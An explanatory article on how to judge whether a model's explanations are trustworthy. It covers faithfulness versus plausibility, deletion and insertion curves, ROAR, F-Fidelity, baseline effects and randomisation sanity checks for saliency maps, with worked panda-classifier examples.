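# How to Evaluate Whether a Model's Explanations Are Trustworthy: Criteria and Metrics

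## Explanations of model decisions and what it means to trust them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to show why a model gave a particular answer. It is needed because some models, especially deep neural networks, compute their answers from millions of learned parameters that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have built many methods for producing explanations, but checking the explanations is harder because one can look reasonable and still misdescribe the model.

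Many of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. A photograph might get 0.90 for "panda", 0.07 for "black bear" and 0.03 for "badger". These scores are probabilities that add up to 1, and a neural network computes them from raw numbers called logits.

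Most tests of explanations track the score of a single class as the input changes. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write this score as $s(x)$, where $x$ is the input, with the class held fixed. If blurring part of a photograph changes the model's answer from "panda" to "black bear", the test still measures the score for "panda".

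### Four kinds of explanation

An explanation is any output meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. Without one, a user gets only the prediction.

An attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its influence on the output. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices, where a house's above-average size raised its predicted price by 50,000 and its excellent location added another 30,000. Negative numbers mark features that lowered the output. When the features are pixels, software can draw the numbers over the image as colours to make a heatmap.

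A rationale marks part of the input as what mattered, without assigning numbers to it. For a film review that a model classified as negative, the rationale might be the words "dull, endless second half". People often make rationales from attributions by keeping the few features with the highest numbers.

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a research seminar, describes prototype explanations as ones in which an input belongs to a class because it looks like a representative of that class. In some image models, each prototype is a learned pattern that should stand for one part of an object, so the explanation might be that an image shows a cardinal because one patch resembles a red crest.

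A self-explanation is a reason that a language model writes for its own answer. For example, a model might label an email as spam and add that the sender asks for bank details.

Other kinds of explanation exist, such as simple models that imitate a complicated one, but people who design tests have focused mostly on attributions. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that propose metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, 25 of which apply to attributions. They found published uses of only two groups for natural-language explanations, although they expect that fifteen more would carry over.

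### What "trustworthy" can mean

Someone who calls an explanation trustworthy may mean that it is faithful to the model, that the model's reasoning is sound, or that people who see it rely on the model to the right degree. One of these can easily be true without the others. If a classifier recognises pandas by the bamboo behind them, it is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with what the label means. A heatmap that highlights the bamboo is faithful, but it shows that the model's reasoning is bad. A heatmap that highlights the animal's face would be more reassuring but unfaithful to the model.

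*Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Fel and Vigouroux, 2020) describes an experiment that deliberately degraded image classifiers, either by adding noise to up to 30% of their layers or by training them on data with up to 30% of the labels wrong. The explanations' scores on a faithfulness metric did not fall. An accurate description of a bad model is still accurate, so a high faithfulness score is not evidence that the model is good.

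Stumpf and colleagues separate reliance from trust. An observer can measure reliance by counting how often users adopt a system's recommendations, but trust is a relation between a person and a system, and they see no distinct way to measure it. In practice, it matters whether users rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) uses the term "appropriate trust" for a user's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones and act on the difference. Accepting every prediction is appropriate only if the model never errs, so an explanation that makes people more confident in all predictions may lead them to make worse decisions.

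Faithfulness should arguably be evaluated before other properties. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, she is assessing reasoning that the model never used. A developer who uses an unfaithful explanation to look for the misleading feature behind an error may likewise correct the wrong thing. Published metrics also emphasize faithfulness, with 18 of the 41 metric groups in *Unifying VXAI* targeting it directly, more than any other property.

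### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

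The problem is worse when explanations are written in natural language. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce text that people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that this text matches the model's computation. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that fluent and persuasive text from current systems can miss the computations that led to the answer, and says that measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

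Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with the evidence a human annotator marked also measures plausibility, because the annotator marked what the model *should* have used.

Better user performance doesn't prove that an explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they could spot the model's errors from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decided.

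Defining faithfulness as accuracy about a model's "true reasoning process" is difficult because nobody has direct access to that process, and it isn't obvious what it would be in a network of millions of numbers. Shanklin and colleagues instead define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's *behaviour* on a particular input, which a test can observe through the score. This makes measurement possible but leaves open which behaviour to look at, and metrics based on different behaviours can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. No explanation can be perfectly faithful either, because it simplifies the model and so loses information. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and which inputs, instead of looking for a counterexample that disproves it outright.

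### Why looking at heatmaps is not enough

A heatmap depends on both the model and the explanation method, and either can be at fault. Papers on explanation methods nevertheless often show a few heatmaps and rely on readers to agree that they look right. If a model classifies an image of a panda and the heatmap highlights the panda, the model may have used the animal and the method may have reported this correctly. But the model may instead have used the bamboo, while a faulty method highlighted the most conspicuous object. A heatmap that highlights the bamboo could come from a flawed model and a working method, or from a sound model and a broken method. Dembinsky and colleagues describe these four combinations and conclude that judging a heatmap by its looks gives the right verdict only when the model and method both work.

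Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs, skews people's errors toward accepting explanations that match their expectations. A viewer who thinks pandas are recognisable by their faces will take a heatmap that highlights the face as a success. Developers are especially prone to this bias with their own systems, and they also choose which examples to publish. Ordinary users don't provide much of a check either. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

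### The criteria that surveys list

Researchers have responded by listing properties that a good explanation should have and devising a metric for each. At the seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications, many of which overlap or have several names. Löfström and colleagues reduced the criteria in fifteen surveys to eleven, which they assign to the model, the explanation or the user. They found no agreed threshold for any of the eleven, so researchers can show that one method beats another without knowing whether either is good enough.

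Fel and Vigouroux work with a shorter list of five:

- faithfulness, under the name fidelity: explanations reflect the behaviour of the model
- stability: similar inputs of the same class get similar explanations
- generalizability, or representativity: explanations represent how the model works in general and do not hang on a single training example
- consistency: different models trained on the same task give the same explanations
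- comprehensibility: people can understand the explanation

They chose these from several earlier works that propose such properties. Other lists give the same words different meanings. In a list of nine properties by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec, stability concerns similar inputs to one fixed model and does not involve classes, while representativeness is the number of inputs an explanation covers. It is also unclear how to measure all nine correctly.

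The phrase "the same class" sets a stronger requirement than stability between near-identical inputs. If a model classifies many photographs of pandas correctly, the explanations should all point to the same evidence, such as the dark fur around the eyes, because members of a class share something that defines it, and a model that has learned the class should detect it in each new member. If the heatmap highlights the eyes in one photograph, a paw in the next and a corner of the sky in the third, then either the model has no general rule for pandas or the explanation method does not reveal it.

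This requirement should allow some variation. A panda photographed from behind has no visible eyes, and members of some classes, such as chairs, can look very different from one another. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the features are relevant, since a model that always identifies pandas by the bamboo around them would meet the requirement.

### Several meanings of "consistency"

Papers on explanations use the word "consistency" in different ways. Dembinsky and colleagues use it for getting the same explanation on repeated runs. This can fail even when the model and input stay the same, because some explanation methods draw random samples. Fel and Vigouroux's list defines consistency as agreement between models, but they base their measure on a different idea, that one explanation should not justify two contradictory predictions. In the panda example, consistency means using the same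 evidence throughout a class. The table gives each meaning its own name, which the later sections also use.

| What should hold | Name in the later sections |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one input and one model give the same explanation | repeatability |
| A model retrained on slightly different data gives an input much the same explanation | retraining stability |
| Different inputs of one class get explanations that point to the same evidence | same-class consistency |
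| Models that contradict each other about an input give different explanations | relative consistency |

Input stability is separate from all four and means that one model gives nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs. Löfström and colleagues record another use of "consistency", in which non-identical inputs should not have identical explanations. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with same-class consistency, since two explanations can point to the same evidence without being identical. But it favors differences between explanations, while same-class consistency favors similarity.

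Two models can make the same predictions from different features, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

### Comparing two attributions

Evaluating any of these properties except comprehensibility and faithfulness requires a measure of how similar two explanations are. For attributions, two common choices are Spearman rank correlation and cosine similarity.

Spearman correlation looks only at the order of the features. Rank the features in each attribution from most to least important, take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature, and compute

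$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Cosine similarity uses the numbers themselves and treats each attribution as an arrow:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles.

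Three attributions for a panda photograph might score the eyes, ears and background, in that order, as $a = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1)$, $b = (0.9, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $c = (0.35, 0.33, 0.32)$. The ears and background swap ranks between $a$ and $b$, so the rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, and the Spearman correlation is $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. The cosine similarity is $0.85/0.86$, or about 0.99, because the large value for the eyes dominates. Between $a$ and $c$ the ranks are the same, so $\rho$ is 1, but the cosine similarity drops to 0.77 because $a$ puts most of its weight on the eyes and $c$ spreads its weight almost evenly. Whether two attributions agree therefore depends partly on the measure. In a real image, thousands of pixels have attributions near zero, and the order of these unimportant pixels can strongly affect the Spearman correlation.

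Fel and Vigouroux tested six candidate measures with two simple checks, moving a spot across an image and adding increasing amounts of noise. All six passed, so the checks did little to help choose among them. They chose Spearman correlation because they saw an attribution as essentially a ranking of features. They convert the correlation into a distance by taking $1 - |\rho|$. Because of the absolute value, a completely reversed ranking oddly counts as a perfect match.

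Both measures compare feature 1 with feature 1, feature 2 with feature 2, and so on. This works for two explanations of the same photograph, but not for explanations of two different photographs of pandas, because the eyes are at different pixels. Two heatmaps that both mark the eyes perfectly could have a similarity close to zero. A test of same-class consistency has to match up the evidence first, for example by naming the body part under each highlighted region.

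## Removing the cited evidence: tests of faithfulness

Tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, most often by deleting part of the input. If a classifier recognised a panda by its eyes, covering the eyes should lower the score for "panda", and covering a patch of sky should barely change it. A program can check this on thousands of images without anyone deciding what the right explanation is.

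### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed this idea into a test of heatmaps. Their program divides an image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and ranks the squares by their heatmap values. It overwrites the top square with random colours, records the model's score, overwrites the next square, and continues for 100 squares, which cover 15.7% of the image. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares and $L$ is the number of squares overwritten, the result for one image is the area over the perturbation curve:

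$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)})\right]$$

The program averages this over all images. A good ranking makes the score fall early and gives a large AOPC.

Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the final score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, came first on all three. All five researchers helped invent LRP, but they argue that the test does not favour it. Heatmaps based on gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, did worse than a random order on one dataset. The classifier was trained on a different dataset, and the researchers suspect that its gradients were unreliable on these less familiar images.

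*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead plotted the score against the fraction of pixels removed and measured the area *under* the curve, so low values are good. It also introduced the reverse test, insertion, which starts from an image without detail and adds pixels in order of importance. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so a large area is good in this test.

The deletion and insertion tests both have to replace missing pixels with something. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

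The two tests also favour different heatmaps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion gives higher scores to heatmaps that spread importance widely, because these add useful secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an artificial one.

A small example shows how a deletion curve works. Suppose a model's score for "panda" starts at 0.05 and each visible feature adds a fixed amount: 0.40 for the eyes, 0.25 for the ears, 0.15 for the paws and 0.05 for the bamboo. With all four visible, the score is 0.90. Explanation A gives each feature its true contribution. Explanation B swaps the numbers for the ears and the bamboo.

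| Parts covered | Score in A's order (eyes, ears, paws, bamboo) | Score in B's order (eyes, bamboo, paws, ears) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.33 for A and 0.43 for B, so A scores better. But the curve depends only on the order of the parts. Explanation C, with 0.27 for the eyes, 0.26 for the ears, 0.25 for the paws and 0.07 for the bamboo, gets the same area as A even though it gives the first three parts almost equal importance.

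### Four formulas and what they reward

Faithfulness correlation also takes the sizes of the attributions into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=m}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x_{S\to b})\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, $S$ is a set of $m$ features, and $x_{S\to b}$ is the input with those features set to the baseline. The measure is high when sets with large total attributions also cause large drops in the score. With four parts and $m = 2$, there are six pairs to check:

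| Parts covered | Actual drop | Sum of B's attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes, ears | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Eyes, paws | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Eyes, bamboo | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Ears, paws | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Ears, bamboo | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Paws, bamboo | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.40. A's attributions add up to the actual drops, so its correlation is 1, while C's is 0.78. A photograph has too many sets of pixels to try them all, so Bhatt and colleagues test a random sample, which gives an estimate that may be off.

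Correlation still ignores scale. If someone doubled all of A's numbers, it would stay at 1. Infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, penalises such errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input, $\phi^\top I$ is the drop that the attributions imply, and the bracket on the right is the actual drop. Lower values are better. If visible parts count as 1, covered parts count as 0, and the evaluator covers one part at a time, A has an infidelity of 0. Doubling its attributions raises this to about 0.06. The result depends on which changes the evaluator draws, so a method can score well under slight noise and badly when whole regions disappear.

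For rationales, which have no numbers, Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020. If $R$ is the rationale,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because the model should do badly without the evidence it relied on, and low sufficiency, because that evidence alone should be enough for the prediction. In the panda model, the rationale "eyes and ears" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A rationale that includes all four parts scores better on both, with 0.85 and 0, but a reader can't tell from it which parts mattered. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length.

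### Inputs unlike the training data

The panda model is additive, so covering a part only removes that part's contribution. But a neural network was probably never trained on photographs with grey holes, so its score may fall because the holes make the image unusual, regardless of what they cover.

This effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

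An uninformative explanation can therefore pass a deletion test. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) compared deleting pixels in a random order with deleting them in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's internal layers. The score fell faster with the random order, which contains no information about the model. Random deletion scatters holes over the whole image, and this may confuse a network more than one large hole does.

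### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to get around this. An explanation method first produces a heatmap for every training and test image. The test then replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour and trains networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each level. Because these networks were trained on images with replaced pixels, a fall in their accuracy should mean that useful information is gone. A better explanation method should produce a larger fall.

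They ran ROAR on three image datasets and compared each method with two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and an edge-detection filter. Plain gradients and two well-known refinements, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

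An obvious objection to ROAR is that it tests a new network rather than the one the explanations describe. Suppose that a network recognises pandas only by their eyes and the heatmaps correctly show this. Once the eyes are removed, a new network can learn to use the ears and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give a correct explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They hope that accuracy will fall sharply when more of the input is removed, which would reveal the redundancy. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR reveals more about the key features of a dataset than about a particular model.

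The same difficulty affects the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to validate ROAR. It has 16 features, of which four carry information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on the sign of $z$, and $a$ is zero for the other twelve features. A deliberately bad ranking puts those twelve first. Removing them without retraining quickly lowers a linear model's accuracy, whereas under ROAR accuracy doesn't fall until all twelve are gone. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share the large noise term $d\eta$, and a linear model can use the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel that noise. The original model does depend on them, so the test without retraining partly reflects what this model uses, while ROAR reflects where the information in the data lies.

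ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed regions. The outline of the missing pixels can itself reveal the class, as a panda-shaped hole would, which is known as leakage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated version presented at a 2026 workshop) demonstrates a different bias. Song, Cha and Seo removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with rectangles. Neither method uses any information about the model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangles as a much better explanation.

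Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of existing methods. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce ROAR's biases. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's heatmaps brought that method level with two competitors.

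These findings cast some doubt on the higher scores of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels all over the image. Part of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the regions they remove. However, the evidence on blurring comes only from images, and results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

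### F-Fidelity: making the holes familiar

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, which appeared at a 2025 conference, keep closer to the original model. They copy it and train the copy a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction $\beta$ of each input. This happens once, without reference to any explanation, so heatmaps cannot leak information into the training. The test then takes the $s$ features with the highest attributions and removes a random portion of them, never more than the fraction $\beta$ of the whole input. It repeats this with new random draws and computes

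$$\text{FFid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{1}[f_r(x_i)=y_i] - P\left(f_r(\tilde{x}_i)=y_i\right)\right)$$

where $f_r$ is the further-trained copy, $y_i$ is the correct label, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the input after a random removal and $P$ is the share of draws on which the copy is still right. High values are good. A companion measure removes features from outside the top $s$, and low values are good there.

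To check the test, Zheng and colleagues took heatmaps from an established method and replaced increasingly large portions of them with noise. A sound test should rank the resulting versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and this order when the tests removed the most important pixels, with signs reversed so that 1 is perfect and −1 is exactly backwards. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes random portions but doesn't train the model further.

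| Images and heatmaps | Plain deletion | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four rows, so much of the gain seems to come from removing less at a time. The extra training helped on the hardest case, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, though the ranking there was still imperfect. ROAR favored noisy Grad-CAM heatmaps here but blurred ones in the experiments by Song and colleagues, and the two results are hard to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ROAR fails because of leakage and poor convergence during retraining.

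When the tests instead kept the important pixels and removed the others, all four ranked the image explanations perfectly by the same overall measure. However, Hooker and colleagues found that a version of ROAR that keeps the top pixels barely separated one explanation method from another, so keeping pixels isn't the better test in general. The F-Fidelity experiments mostly involve recognising added noise, which is easier than choosing between two reasonable methods.

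Plain deletion produced nearly perfect rankings on text (film reviews and yes-or-no questions), apparently because the language models coped well with missing words. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first checking how much accuracy a model loses when random parts of its input are removed. Plain deletion is good enough if the loss is small, but F-Fidelity is safer if the loss is large, as it often is for image and time-series models. F-Fidelity still scores a modified copy of the model, so the objection to ROAR applies to it in a weaker form.

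The evaluator must also decide how many features to remove. Zheng and colleagues consider an idealised case in which features fall into groups of equal influence and the attributions rank them correctly. They prove that, as $s$ grows, FFid⁺ rises until the most influential group is complete, and that it eventually falls. A peak in the score can therefore indicate how many features are in that group.

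Scores on any of these tests are hard to compare across datasets. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied two deletion metrics and three other measures to common attribution methods on 32 datasets. They conclude that the data's complexity and feature distribution seem to affect the results most. Samek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in images, where AOPC was higher for photographs of single objects than for cluttered scenes with evidence almost everywhere.

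### How the baseline can favour a method

Many attribution methods also measure a feature's contribution against a baseline, such as a black pixel or an average one. If the test uses the same baseline, the method has an advantage.

A panda's dark eye patches show why. Suppose that a model's score is

$$s = 0.5 - 0.4e + 0.3b$$

where $e$ is the brightness of the eye patches and $b$ that of the belly, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the photograph, $e = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the score is 0.8. Compared with black, the eye patches contribute nothing, because they are already black, and the belly contributes 0.3. Compared with medium grey, the eye patches contribute 0.2 and the belly 0.15. Both explanations describe the same model correctly, but they rank the two parts in opposite orders.

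When a deletion test paints parts black, the explanation with the black baseline has an area of 0.58 and the one with the grey baseline has an area of 0.73. When the test paints parts grey, the areas are 0.64 and 0.61 respectively. A smaller area is better, so in each case the explanation that shares the test's baseline does best.

Published comparisons contain both matches and mismatches of this kind. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the explanation method RISE along with their two tests. RISE estimates importance by dimming random parts of an image to black, and their deletion test also replaces pixels with a constant. It is unclear how much this similarity helped RISE. Hooker and colleagues, in contrast, computed integrated gradients against a black image but replaced the removed pixels with the average colour. Retraining teaches a network to ignore the replacement colour, but it doesn't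 change the pixel ranking that the black baseline produced.

Bhatt and colleagues list several possible baselines, including the average of the training data, an input for which the model's output is close to zero, and a replacement learned by a generative model. None of them is neutral for every model. Samek and colleagues used random colours because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if arbitrary replacements lowered the model's score. Repeating a test with several baselines at least shows whether the choice of baseline changes which explanation method scores best.

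An explanation method can share more than a baseline with the test used to evaluate it, because it can also be trained to do well on that test. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote ten removal-based metrics in a common notation and trained a neural network to produce explanations that score well on them. The network achieved the best overall result on those metrics across 12 tasks. This shows that it learned to predict how a model's score responds to the removals used in training. A test that was not used in training is needed to check whether its explanations are also right about the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

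## Randomising the model: does the explanation change?

Unlike deletion tests, which change the input, randomisation tests replace the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random numbers and compute a new explanation for the same input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its heatmap for a panda photograph matches the trained network's, the explanation method seems not to depend on what the trained network learned.

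In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests and applied them to popular methods for making heatmaps, also called saliency maps.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test starts with the top layer of a trained network, which computes the class scores. The tester gives this layer random weights, recomputes the heatmap and compares it with the original. The next layer down then gets random weights too, and so on until no learned weights remain. For Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, with similar results.

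The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a new network on them. The network had to predict the shuffled labels for over 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. If an explanation method produces the same heatmaps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the method can't be showing how images relate to their labels.

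Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of heatmaps in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations, one that kept the signs of the attributions and one that used their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. The fourth, HOG similarity, compares the directions of edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while passing gradients back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting heatmaps by Grad-CAM's. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They did change after label shuffling, but they still marked most of the digit. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that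 marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

For integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient × input, the verdict depended on the signs. Both multiply gradients by pixel values (when the baseline is black), so a dark pixel gets a small attribution whatever the weights are. An invented example with four parts of a panda shows the effect:

| Part | Brightness | Trained gradient | Trained attribution | Random gradient | Random attribution |
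|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belly | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.6 | −0.60 |
| Face | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Ear | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.7 | −0.07 |
| Eye patch | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.00 |

Both attributions rank the parts in the same order by absolute value, so the Spearman correlation is 1, but it falls to −0.4 when the signs are kept. Similarly, on ImageNet, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signed correlation had already dropped to about zero. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also traced the similarity to this multiplication and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

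### Why a faithful heatmap might stay the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the task. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains a digit and nothing else. A random network may respond to the digit simply because the rest of the image is empty, while a trained network responds to it for good reason. Both heatmaps then highlight the digit, and their similarity is no evidence against the explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld would therefore average the difference over several tasks:

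$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \left[H(x;M_t)-H(x;M')\right]P(t\mid x)$$

Here $H$ is the heatmap, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random model and $P(t\mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The original test uses only the natural task for each dataset.

They then designed tasks for which they knew which part of the image a good model must use. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. After training, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, whereas with a random network they highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned. However, the evidence consists of example heatmaps and doesn't show that the method is informative on ordinary photographs.

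Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the similarity measures and to the order of randomisation. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two heatmaps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two heatmaps of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. A method that outputs pure noise would thus get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy, which gives gradient-based heatmaps an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

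Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the grass behind an animal, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass unmarked both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. For a single neuron with random weights, Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

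Some networks change even less because they have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. If randomisation barely changes a model, a faithful explanation should barely change either.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradients and integrated gradients in a deletion test that blurred the highest-ranked regions. This reverses the order from the randomisation test. Most of these researchers helped to invent LRP, and deletion tests have their own biases. Under ROAR, for example, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both did worse than a random ranking. The deletion result therefore doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is better, but it does undermine using randomisation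 scores to rank methods. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether an explanation changes at all.

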